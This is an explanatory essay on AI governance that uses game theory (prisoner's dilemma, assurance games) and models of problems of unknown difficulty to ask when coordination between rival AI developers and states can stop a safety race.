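# When AI Governance Can Make a Difference: Coordination Difficulty, Policy Traps and the Timing of Lock-in

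## The claim and the terms it needs

AI governance is the study and practice of how people make decisions about artificial intelligence, and of the institutions that would help them decide well. Allan Dafoe defined it in roughly those terms in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford. The field covers current issues such as surveillance and automated lending, as well as the larger problem of how humanity manages the arrival of far more capable systems.

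A handful of companies, known as frontier AI developers, are central to that larger problem. They build the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete with one another, and governments, especially those of the United States and China, compete through them. Commentators call this a race. Dafoe worried that developers who believe the winner will take everything have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety.

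One view is that governance work is most useful where rivals could coordinate but will not do so without help. Outside effort adds little if they would hold back anyway, and it is wasted if no available measure could get them to.

### Why developers may spend too little on safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, gave an early account of the problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They began with the ordinary reasons for a company to make safe products: customers pay more for them, courts award damages for harm, and regulators set rules. They argued that these reasons appear weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and often the developer and the regulator cannot either. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product.

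Competition can weaken the incentive further. Suppose several companies are building similar systems and finishing first is worth more than finishing second. One company moves money from safety testing into speed. This improves its expected place in the race at the others' expense, so they cut their safety spending too. The companies end up in about the same order as if nobody had cut, but with riskier systems.

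Askell and colleagues presented their argument as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios. They assumed that whoever comes first gains at least a moderate advantage, but conceded that late entrants to a market often do better. They also asked why drug companies, which gain from speed too, do not race to the bottom in the same way. They answered that regulation, liability and market pressure already make companies in older industries bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

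They described a coordination problem, a situation in which all parties would do better by acting together than by acting separately. Game theorists often use the phrase more narrowly, but the broad sense suits policy better because an outsider rarely knows at the start exactly which game the rivals are playing.

### Companies, jurisdictions and states

A government can pass a law that binds all the rival companies in its country, so that no firm is put at a disadvantage by complying. Companies can also try to regulate themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compared two American programmes, the chemical industry's Responsible Care and the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Observers generally rate the nuclear programme more highly, perhaps because a federal regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. Competition law also limits what companies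 may arrange among themselves, since it exists partly to stop collusion that hurts consumers.

Jurisdictions within a country, such as American states, can also face a coordination problem, because a legislature that acts alone may fear that companies will leave for a neighbour with looser rules. Askell and colleagues raised the same concern about nations, since AI companies can relocate fairly easily. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* lists this fear among the reasons most countries hesitate to regulate the industry strictly.

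Coordination is much harder between states, because no authority stands above them. Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a classic article on arms and mistrust, that governments cannot bind even their own successors. A rival that sincerely wants restraint today may have new leaders in five years who do not. Success at one level can therefore be undermined at another. For example, a national law may solve the coordination problem among domestic companies but leave their government more anxious about foreign ones.

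### The default outcome

To judge an intervention, we have to know the default outcome, which is what would have happened without it. This includes whatever customers, courts, insurers and other campaigners would have done anyway, so the default outcome is not the same as the worst case or a world in which nobody acts.

Suppose a foundation pays for talks between two developers, who then agree to test each other's models before release. If they would have agreed a month later anyway, the funding added a month of testing, but if they would never have met, it added the whole agreement. The signed document looks the same in both cases, so the foundation's credit depends on what would have happened by default. Economists call the benefit from one more unit of effort the marginal value of that effort.

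People can reasonably disagree about the default because it is a forecast about a world that nobody will observe. Some researchers start from it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* uses a simple model to examine whether developers would, by default, prevent destructive bargaining failures between their systems, before considering possible interventions.

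Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a similar question about the race itself in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two profit-maximising firms that each choose how fast to advance. The further the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, the more likely a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Racing is the only equilibrium if the danger is low enough, and restraint is the only one if it is high enough. In the high-danger case, the firms would show restraint even if no regulator demanded it. At intermediate levels of danger, both equilibria are possible, and the default depends on what each firm expects the other to do. An outsider who could shift those expectations might change the result.

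### Two games and their stable outcomes

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side gains by changing course alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about being together. Once both are in the same shop, neither wants to go to the other shop alone, even the one who would have preferred it. A stable outcome need not be anybody's favourite, and there can be more than one, since in this example meeting at either shop is stable.

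Two developers, A and B, can each restrain themselves or race. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B. Four is best and one is worst.

In a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
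| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Under mutual restraint, each developer gets 3 but could get 4 by racing alone, so mutual restraint is not stable. If only one races, the other gets 1 and could get 2 by racing too. If both race, each gets 2, and a developer that stops alone drops to 1. Mutual racing is therefore the only stable outcome, although both developers would get 3 if neither raced.

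An assurance game differs in one respect. Each side now likes mutual restraint better than racing ahead alone, perhaps because it fears that even a winner would lose control of the system it had built:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side wants to do whatever the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable here. A developer that abandons restraint alone falls from 4 to 3, and one that stops racing alone falls from 2 to 1. Writers also call this game a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for smaller game apart.

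Rivals do not always consider all four cells. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built, and if both did, but not if neither did, and concluded that Britain should build.

### What talk and trust can do

Suppose A believes that B will restrain itself with probability *p*. Write *R* for A's payoff from mutual restraint, *T* for racing while B holds back, *P* for mutual racing, and *S* for holding back while B races. Following the rule that Askell and colleagues use, A should restrain itself if

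*pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* > *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the left side comes to 2*p* + 1 and the right side to 2*p* + 2, so A scores one point more by racing at every value of *p*. Trust therefore cannot help, because A does better by racing even when it fully believes B's promise of restraint.

In the assurance game the inequality becomes 3*p* + 1 > *p* + 2, which is true whenever *p* is above one half. A developer that thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back should therefore hold back too. Anything that raises both developers' confidence above one half, such as a conversation or a record of kept promises, can move them from the bad stable outcome to the good one without changing the payoffs.

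The threshold depends on the stakes. For any assurance game it is (*P* − *S*) / (*R* − *T* + *P* − *S*). Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a trust dilemma, and that modest confidence in the other side's restraint would be enough to stop it because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. Raising the value of mutual restraint from 4 to 10 does lower the threshold, from one half to one eighth. But if mutual restraint stays at 4 and holding back alone is a disaster, worth −10, the threshold rises to twelve thirteenths, or about 92 per cent. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind mistrust between states. A government that expects to end up at a rival's mercy if it holds back alone may want near-certainty that the rival will hold back too, even when both sides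 would prefer to stop.

Laboratory experiments show that communication helps players coordinate in assurance games but does not guarantee that they will. The economist Andreas Blume, reviewing earlier stag-hunt studies, reports that players struggled to reach the better outcome without communicating but reached it regularly when they had to exchange costless messages first. *Coordination with Communication under Oath* cites a classic 1992 experiment in which only one player could send messages and 65 per cent of outcomes were efficient.

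The game theorist Robert Aumann gave a reason to expect less from talk. In the assurance table above, a developer that secretly means to race still prefers its rival to hold back, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. It would therefore promise restraint whatever it intended. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested this and found that talk did move players towards the better outcome, but how well it worked depended on the payoffs, and agreements were fragile when each player cared which move the other made. AI developers and governments do care what their rivals do, so the encouraging results may overstate how much talk would help them.

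*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared seeing what a rival has done with hearing what it intends to do, in several games including both of these. It found observation more effective in games where the payoffs gave players no reason to believe a message.

A prisoner's dilemma requires a stronger remedy, a change to the game itself. A fine for racing lowers *T*, and a law can remove the option to race altogether. Repetition also helps. If the same rivals meet repeatedly with no known end, each can punish a betrayal later, and the choice comes to resemble an assurance game. Askell and colleagues observe that any change in payoffs or beliefs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but a change that solves a stag hunt may not solve a prisoner's dilemma.

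Some theorists go further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) records their criticism that a true prisoner's dilemma is unsolvable by definition, and that the stag hunt is the better model where cooperation is difficult but possible. If they are right, it matters a good deal which game the AI race is, and opinion is divided. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma, and disputes that assumption. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The same companies could face both games in different decisions.

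### Three questions inside the word "tractable"

People who choose among causes often ask whether a problem is tractable. The word runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the problem can be solved at all with the means available. Chatham House (2026), the London institute for international affairs, allows for limited coordination in narrow domains but sees a fundamental misalignment among the main players at the frontier. In another chapter of the same report, it calls cooperation on AI "near impossible". Katzke and Futerman are far more hopeful, mainly because they think states have more to fear from the race itself.

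Another question is whether extra effort changes the odds. A problem with a 95 per cent chance of being solved without extra effort is solvable by any ordinary standard, yet more work can add at most five percentage points. If the chance is 10 per cent, a good negotiator might raise it a lot or not at all, and we can't tell which from that figure alone.

The last is whether it will stay possible to act. Lock-in is the state in which undoing an earlier decision would take more than the parties able to undo it are willing to give up. It can rule out a solution that was once possible. Delay can also make a solution more feasible. Chatham House suggests that durable governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, once inaction does more political damage than coordination. Dafoe drew a lesson from the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells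 had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, but when the time came to decide, much depended on who had expertise and access to the people in charge. Dafoe expected any detailed plan for AI made many years ahead to fail, and argued for building competence and credibility early so that people would be ready to make a plan when they needed one.

The following sections cover, in order, whether rivals can solve the problem, whether more effort changes the odds, and how long the opportunity lasts.

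## How difficulty determines what an intervention is worth

Usually nobody knows how much effort a problem needs, even to within a factor of ten, so campaigners can't easily decide whether to add more. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in Oxford, set out a way to reason about such problems in a series of essays he began in 2014. Most of his examples come from science, such as fusion power and medical research, but he thought the approach might also suit political lobbying.

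### The threshold model

The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives each problem a threshold, *D*. Effort below *D* achieves nothing, and effort of *D* or more solves the problem completely.

Suppose campaigners have put in effort *R* and could add a little more. If the difficulty *D* is below *R*, they have already succeeded, and if it is far above *R*, they will still fail. The extra effort makes a difference only if *D* lies just above *R*, so its value is the chance of that multiplied by the stake (what a solution is worth).

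That chance depends on what we believe about *D*. Suppose we can say only that *D* lies somewhere between *a* and *b*, and that it is as likely to fall in one tenfold step of that range as in any other. In mathematical terms, ln *D* is uniform between ln *a* and ln *b*. The chance of success by effort *R* is then the share of the interval that *R* has covered:

*P* = ln(*R*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*).

The slope of this curve, 1 / (*R* ln(*b*/*a*)), is the chance gained from one more unit of effort. It is inversely proportional to *R*.

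For example, suppose the threshold lies between $1 million and $1 billion. Each doubling of total spending adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million. An extra $1 million adds 1.4 points to a campaign with a $10 million budget, but only 0.14 points to one with $100 million. Cotton-Barratt calls this logarithmic returns.

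In this model, doubling the effort on a problem helps as much when the chance of success is 10 per cent as when it is 50 per cent. A dollar does the most good at the start, when few others have spent anything. If this model is right, the case for working on problems of middling difficulty fails, and looking for neglected ones is better.

These figures apply before any money is spent. If a campaign has already spent *R* without success, *D* must be higher than *R*, and the chance that one more unit will succeed becomes 1 / (*R* ln(*b*/*R*)). After an unsuccessful $100 million, the next $1 million adds about 0.43 percentage points. This figure starts to rise once spending passes about $370 million, but only because we assumed that $1 billion would certainly be enough. The essay also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and under which the value of another dollar keeps falling.

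Difficulty matters little in this model. Cotton-Barratt measures tractability as *p* / ln(*y*/*z*), where *z* is the effort spent so far and *p* is the chance of success by the time the total reaches *y*. For the same *p*, raising *y* from ten times *z* to a thousand times *z* only cuts tractability to a third, because the logarithm of 1,000 is three times that of 10. He concludes that tractability rarely changes the overall estimate by more than about a factor of ten, except for problems that are probably impossible or that nobody could solve soon, such as sending people to other stars.

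### When the middle matters most

A peak appears when we know roughly where the threshold lies. Perhaps earlier negotiations suggest that a similar agreement takes about $50 million of work, and that both $1 million and $1 billion are unlikely answers. Our beliefs about ln *D* then form a hump, and the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. The logistic curve is a convenient version:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = (ln *R* − *m*) / *s*.

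Here *m* is the logarithm of the effort that would give an even chance of success, and *s* measures how unsure we are about it. *x* is the log-odds of success, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). The derivative of *P* with respect to *x* is e^(−*x*) / (1 + e^(−*x*))², which equals *P*(1 − *P*). So a small improvement in the log-odds is worth most at *P* = 0.5, where the slope is 0.25. At *P* = 0.02 or 0.98, the slope is only 0.0196.

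*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, applies this idea to a badly run software project. An investor hopes to raise the project's chance of being secure from 0 to 10 per cent. A security expert replies that good advice might cut the odds against it from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, a fivefold improvement that still leaves the chance at about zero. If the project had started at 15 per cent, she says, it would make sense to look for ways to reach 30 or even 80 per cent.

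Now take a governance intervention that adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of success by about 1.65:

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 98% | 98.8% | 0.8 |

If the stakes are equal, the intervention is worth nearly ten times as much in the middle case as in the 2 per cent case. But if success in the 2 per cent case were worth ten times as much, the intervention would be worth about the same in both. A funder who considers only the chance of success could therefore reject a hard problem that is worth funding.

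The table also assumes that the same work moves the log-odds by the same amount in every case, which may not be true. For example, a skilled mediator can do a lot for two governments that are already talking, but perhaps nothing for two that refuse to meet.

For a single problem, the gain from one more dollar is *P*(1 − *P*) / (*sR*). If we know *D* precisely enough that *s* is below 1, this gain peaks at *P* = (1 − *s*)/2, which is a 25 per cent chance when *s* is 0.5. The peak comes before the chance reaches one half because *R* is in the denominator. If *s* is 1 or more, there is no peak, and the first dollar is the most valuable. An *s* of 1 means that the middle half of our probability covers a ninefold range of difficulty. The Global Priorities Project essay reserves its method for problems where no tenfold range holds more than 30 per cent of the probability. On a logistic curve, this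 corresponds to an *s* of about 1.9, well above the value of 1 at which the peak disappears.

When we compare different problems, the value of an intervention still peaks at a 50 per cent chance of success, provided that the problems have received the same effort and we are equally unsure about each. People who recommend the middle range usually have this comparison in mind, but they should check that effort and stakes are similar, since a neglected problem with a 10 per cent chance of success can easily offer more per dollar than a crowded one with a 50 per cent chance.

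### High stakes, large interventions and separate parts

Harder problems may well have higher stakes. A ban on a technology that governments consider decisive would be harder to agree than a common form for reporting accidents, but it might also prevent far more harm. At the margin, work on a problem with a 2 per cent chance of being solved needs a stake about 13 times larger to be worth as much as work on one with an even chance. At 0.1 per cent the stake must be 250 times larger, and at one in a million, 250,000 times. Someone who believes that human survival is at issue may accept that the stake is even 250,000 times larger. But the case for the work would then depend on distinguishing a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million, and nobody can estimate a treaty's prospects that precisely.

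*A robust measure of complexity* (2025) finds a related pattern in a model of how much effort a person should put into gathering information for a task. The easier of two tasks should get more effort when the reward is small, and the harder one when the reward is large, so here too the answer does not depend on difficulty alone. However, the model concerns the best amount of effort, not the benefit from a little more.

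The *P*(1 − *P*) rule also applies only to small changes. Suppose a government can offer a package of inspections, trade concessions and security guarantees that adds 4 to the log-odds of success. This would raise a 2 per cent chance to about 53 per cent and a 50 per cent chance to about 98 per cent, so the harder problem gains slightly more. An intervention of this size adds the most to the chance of success when that chance starts at about 12 per cent. A powerful actor should therefore consider harder problems than a small charity would, and charities that could act together should judge a hard problem by what they could do jointly.

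Hard problems may also have easier parts, although success on one part need not bring the whole much closer. The Global Priorities Project essay warns that one part of a problem may account for almost all of the difficulty. Suppose a treaty needs a reliable inspection method, which has a 50 per cent chance, and political consent, which has a 4 per cent chance. If the two are independent, the treaty has a 2 per cent chance. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds of the inspection method raises this to about 2.5 per cent, while the same improvement in political consent raises it to about 3.2 per cent. If only the treaty matters, work on the harder part does more good. The answer changes if the inspection method would be useful without the treaty, for example to a company that wants to show customers how it tests its models.

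Cotton-Barratt applies logarithmic returns to whole fields containing many separate problems, including campaigns for a range of related policy changes. People tend to take the cheapest opportunities first, so each further success costs more. He notes that new drug approvals in the United States grew roughly linearly while research spending grew exponentially, though he allows that other causes may have contributed. He also expects higher returns at the very start of a field. A funder with a broad programme of small governance projects may therefore see steadily diminishing returns, even if the returns on each project follow an S-shaped curve.

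The difficulty of the technical work also matters, because restraint between developers is often meant to gain time for it. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* describes intermediate scenarios in which simple safety methods fail but more demanding ones might work, and recommends governance measures that give the leading projects time to implement them. The extra time would be worth less if the simple methods were enough, and a short delay would be insufficient if no method could work within it.

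### Solutions that would have come anyway

Extra work on a problem that somebody will almost certainly solve can still be worthwhile if it brings the solution sooner. Cotton-Barratt thinks research usually helps in this way, since others would normally make the same discovery later. If everyone together spends *R* dollars on a problem in a given year, one extra dollar spent before that year brings the solution forward by about 1/*R* of a year.

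He gives nuclear fusion as an example. Suppose the world spends $5 billion a year on it, success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50 per cent chance of success by the time total effort has grown a hundredfold. An extra dollar is then worth (1,000/5) × 0.5/ln 100, or about $22. He offers this as a rough estimate, but it shows that even a small acceleration can be worth a lot if the annual benefit is large.

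Some governance problems have the same structure. If a shared system for reporting accidents would prevent $100 million of harm a year, adopting it two years earlier is worth $200 million, even if it was certain to be adopted eventually. The 98 per cent case in the table looks unrewarding only because the table doesn't include when adoption happens.

The calculation is different when the benefit comes only once. Cotton-Barratt's example is a cipher that someone wants to break to read a single message. The same is true of an agreement that has to be in force before a particular AI system exists, because an earlier date helps only if the system would otherwise have arrived first. Suppose an agreement is certain to be reached, a campaign brings it forward by one year, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the dangerous system appears during that year. The campaign then adds 5 percentage points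 to the chance that the agreement is in force in time, which is more than the intervention in the table adds at either end.

These estimates assume that other people do not change what they spend. Cotton-Barratt notes that extra work can attract funders by showing that an area is promising, or lead them to put their money elsewhere. In politics, opponents may also spend more when a campaign starts to succeed.

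### Why ability might be close to what is needed

This leaves open how difficult AI's coordination problems are. In 2019 Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, observed that human ability to coordinate seemed to be within a factor of ten of what AI safety requires. He asked why it was not much higher or lower, since there is no obvious reason for the two to match.

One reply proposed a selection effect. Humanity has already faced world wars, nuclear stand-offs and the threat of biological weapons. If it were very bad at coordinating, one of these would probably have destroyed it, and if it were extremely good, the crises would not have come so close to disaster. In the reply's simple model, a new risk arrives every year, and the ability needed to survive it follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero). Moderate risks are much more common than extreme ones, so a civilisation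 that has survived some close calls should expect its next serious risk to be near the limit of its ability too.

With an ability of 1 on the model's scale, humanity would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving the eighty years since 1945. The chance would have been about 16 per cent with an ability of 2 and about 90 per cent with an ability of 3. Survival is therefore strong evidence against very low ability, but weak evidence about whether ability is good or excellent. The upper limit on estimates of ability comes from the close calls, and it depends on whether coordination or luck prevented disaster in each.

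The reply also depends on the large assumptions that every risk fits on one scale of difficulty and that AI is another draw from the same distribution as earlier dangers. The skills that helped two governments avoid nuclear war may not help a dozen companies slow down a profitable technology. A further assumption is that the historical record is mostly free of what philosophers call the anthropic shadow. People can only look back on a history they survived, so the past may look safer than it was.

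Another respondent suggested that AI risk differs from outside threats because humans create it. A civilisation that could not cooperate at all would never build advanced AI, so any civilisation that faces the problem already has some ability to coordinate. This explains why that ability is not close to zero, but gives no reason to expect it to be nearly enough to solve the problem.

Others rejected the premise and said humanity needs far better coordination than it has. Wei Dai himself had noticed that people could have very different things in mind when they discussed what AI safety needs. The governance documents he had seen mostly assumed that developers could make competitive AI safe at a reasonable cost, and that the task was to stop them from spending too little on safety. Many technical researchers doubted this and thought the world might have to halt or slow AI development, which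 would take much more coordination.

Even if his estimate is right, ability within an order of magnitude of what is needed could leave the problem either in the middle range or nearly hopeless. On the logistic model, a group with a tenth of the effort needed for an even chance has a 24 per cent chance of success if *s* is 2, 9 per cent if *s* is 1, and 1 per cent if *s* is 0.5.

### Learning from failed attempts

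Campaigners learn how difficult a problem is by trying to solve it, but a failure can have more than one explanation. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a person who can spend resources to come up with new approaches and must divide a fixed amount of effort among them. Some approaches are valid and others can never work. A valid approach succeeds at a random time, which is sooner on average if the problem is easy. The person doesn't know which approaches are valid or how hard the problem is.

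If the difficulty were known, the best plan would be to work on each approach for a fixed period, drop it and never return. Wu proves that this changes when the difficulty is unknown. Suppose a first approach fails and the person turns to a second, which fails too. The second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, so the first approach may have been sound but needed more time. In one of Wu's numerical examples, the person works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, then divides effort between the two until 2.25 before starting a third.

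After two failures, the person returns to the first approach because a new one, which takes effort to develop, has lost more of its appeal than the old one. The person has not become more optimistic, since the two failures make quick success less likely on every approach, old or new.

If even a hard problem is solvable, the person in the model never stops developing new approaches, however long success takes. But new approaches eventually stop being worth developing if a hard problem is impossible.

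For AI governance, this means that the failure of one proposed treaty is weak evidence that no treaty can work, and that a proposal abandoned early may deserve another attempt after its alternatives have failed. A failure can raise or lower the value of further effort, depending on how likely success seemed beforehand. Under the *P*(1 − *P*) rule, a small improvement becomes more valuable if the estimated chance of success falls from 80 per cent to 50, but much less valuable if it falls from 20 per cent to 5.

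In Wu's main model, a failed attempt uses up time and effort but does not make the problem harder. Wu leaves it to future work to model cases where a badly implemented policy weakens later ones. Diplomacy often carries this risk, because a treaty that collapses may leave its parties less willing to sign another.

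## When rivals restrain themselves, when they can agree, and when they race

How hard it is to stop a race depends partly on how much worse a catastrophe would be for the racers than losing. If it would be little worse, each will race whatever the other does. If it would be vastly worse, each may stop of its own accord. In between, each will stop only if it trusts the other to stop too.

### One race, three games

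In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, two rivals can each pause or race towards a powerful AI system. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each rival. If both pause, each gets 0.5. If only one races, it has a 0.85 chance of winning and a 0.15 chance of causing a catastrophe, so it expects 0.85 − 0.15*C* and the rival that paused expects −0.15*C*. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 0.25 and they otherwise split the prize evenly, so each expects 0.375 − 0.25*C*.

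If A is sure that B will pause, A gets 0.5 by pausing too and 0.85 − 0.15*C* by racing, so pausing is better if *C* is above about 2.33. If A is sure that B will race, A gets −0.15*C* by pausing and 0.375 − 0.25*C* by racing, so pausing is better only if *C* is above 3.75.

These two thresholds separate three games. When *C* is below 2.33, the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. Between 2.33 and 3.75, they are in an assurance game, where mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Above 3.75, each side pauses of its own accord. The table gives A's payoffs at one value of *C* in each range.

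| *C* | Both pause | A races alone | A pauses alone | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.125 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.45 | −0.375 | Both pause, or both race |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.75 | −0.875 | Both pause |

The trust A needs in B falls sharply as *C* rises through the middle range. At *C* = 2.5, A should pause only if it is at least 83 per cent confident that B will. The threshold is 43 per cent at *C* = 3 and 12.5 per cent at *C* = 3.5.

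The upper threshold depends on how much danger the second racer adds, which is 10 percentage points here. If it added nothing, A would gain by joining a race that B had already started, however large *C* was, and the upper threshold would disappear. If each project had an independent 15 per cent chance of failing, the total risk would be about 28 per cent and the middle range would shrink to between 2.33 and 2.83. If the total risk were 35 per cent, there would be no assurance game. Instead, for *C* between about 1.63 and 2.33, each side would want to do the opposite of its rival. This is the game of chicken, in which a believable promise to pause encourages the other side to race.

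### What moves the thresholds

Roussel and colleagues credit Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) with the first formal model of a race to the bottom in AI safety. In that model, each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

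Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team at safety level *s* cuts safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε*/*n* to its chance of causing a disaster. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if this value exceeds 1. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero.

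Enmity and *C* measure the same thing in different units. At full enmity, a team minds losing as much as it minds a disaster. If we rescale the payoffs so that winning is worth 1 and losing 0, as in the invented example, *C* equals (1 − *e*)/*e*. An enmity of 0.5 gives a *C* of 1, 0.3 gives about 2.33, and 0.2 gives 4. Rivals who came to mind losing less could therefore move from the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game, even if they feared a catastrophe no more than before.

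Knowledge of capabilities usually raises the chance of disaster in this model, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. For two teams with full enmity and *μ* = 1.5, the chance of disaster is 25 per cent if neither team knows either team's capability, 50 per cent if each knows only its own, and 52 per cent if each knows both.

Roussel and colleagues build on this model and allow a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. Two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it as safe as possible. Four variables decide the outcome: the gap in capability between the states, the winner's advantage *W*, the cost of losing control *C*, and the uncertainty *σ* about what it takes to build such a system. *W* runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A racing state that wins has a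 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pausing state has none.

The paper describes four "worlds". In the preemption world both states race, and in the safe harmony world both pause. In the trust world, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. In the subversion world, the leading state pauses and the one behind it races.

For evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, their formulas give a trust world when *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9. The upper limit is so high because a second racer adds little danger. A state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time, which makes the risk of catastrophe 12.3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race.

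Reducing *W* to 0.7 shifts the trust world down to costs of catastrophe between 0.8 and 5.9, so a mutual pause becomes stable at a lower cost. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 has a similar effect on the lower limit but reduces the upper limit to about 2.2. Greater uncertainty about how to build superintelligence therefore makes a pause easier, and it also greatly narrows the range in which diplomats are needed to bring one about.

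Unequal rivals behave differently. Suppose the leading state would win 90 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1 again. Both race if *C* is below about 1, and both pause if it is above about 3.7. Between these values, the leader pauses even if its rival races, while the laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. Reassurance doesn't help here, because the leader is already pausing and the laggard would race whatever the leader did.

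The results depend heavily on the 15 per cent figure, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. But those researchers were judging the danger of advanced AI in general, while the figure in the model should cover only the extra danger that comes from racing. With 5 per cent in place of 15, the trust world for evenly matched states runs from about 2.9 to 5.2. The lower limit nearly doubles even though, in this model, a smaller risk also means a smaller gain in speed.

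### Whether both sides can stop

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept two premises of those who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about survival. They argue that the same premises make racing extremely dangerous. A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres first. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it. Even if the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power over everyone else at home. They conclude that a state would have no reason to build such a system if it were confident that its rival would hold back.

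It is less clear how confident a state would have to be of its rival's restraint before it held back. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. The United States regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so it builds. On these figures it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too, which is hard to reconcile with Katzke and Futerman's view that verification could be far from perfect. They would presumably answer that war and the concentration of power add to the danger of racing. If the total danger were 40 per cent, confidence above 60 per cent would be enough.

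Their argument also depends on states wanting security more than dominance. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake might rather race while its rivals paused than pause with them, and would then be in a prisoner's dilemma.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that states will race even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose a system costs 10 to build and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each side 200, so the expected cost of disaster is 40. If the first state to deploy wins the whole prize, worth *V*, it expects 0.8*V* − 40 − 10. A state that lets its rival deploy first expects −40. The expected cost of disaster is the same either way, so deploying first is better whenever *V* is above 12.5.

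Deploying has a positive expected value only if *V* is above 62.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 62.5 the "suicide region". At *V* = 40, the first to deploy expects to lose 18, but the second expects to lose 40. A worse disaster makes the region larger. If the cost to each side were 400, the lower limit would stay at 12.5 and the upper limit would rise to 112.5.

The loss from disaster cancels out because Tan compares deploying with letting the rival deploy. This assumes that the race is already under way and that one of the states will finish it. If neither state deployed, each would get zero, which is better than losing 18. So within the suicide region, a pause would be stable if each state trusted the other to keep to it, and the two are in an assurance game in which each expects the other to deploy. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work because they leave the payoffs unchanged.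 That objection is stronger when *V* is above 62.5, because a state would then gain by deploying even if it were certain that its rival would wait.

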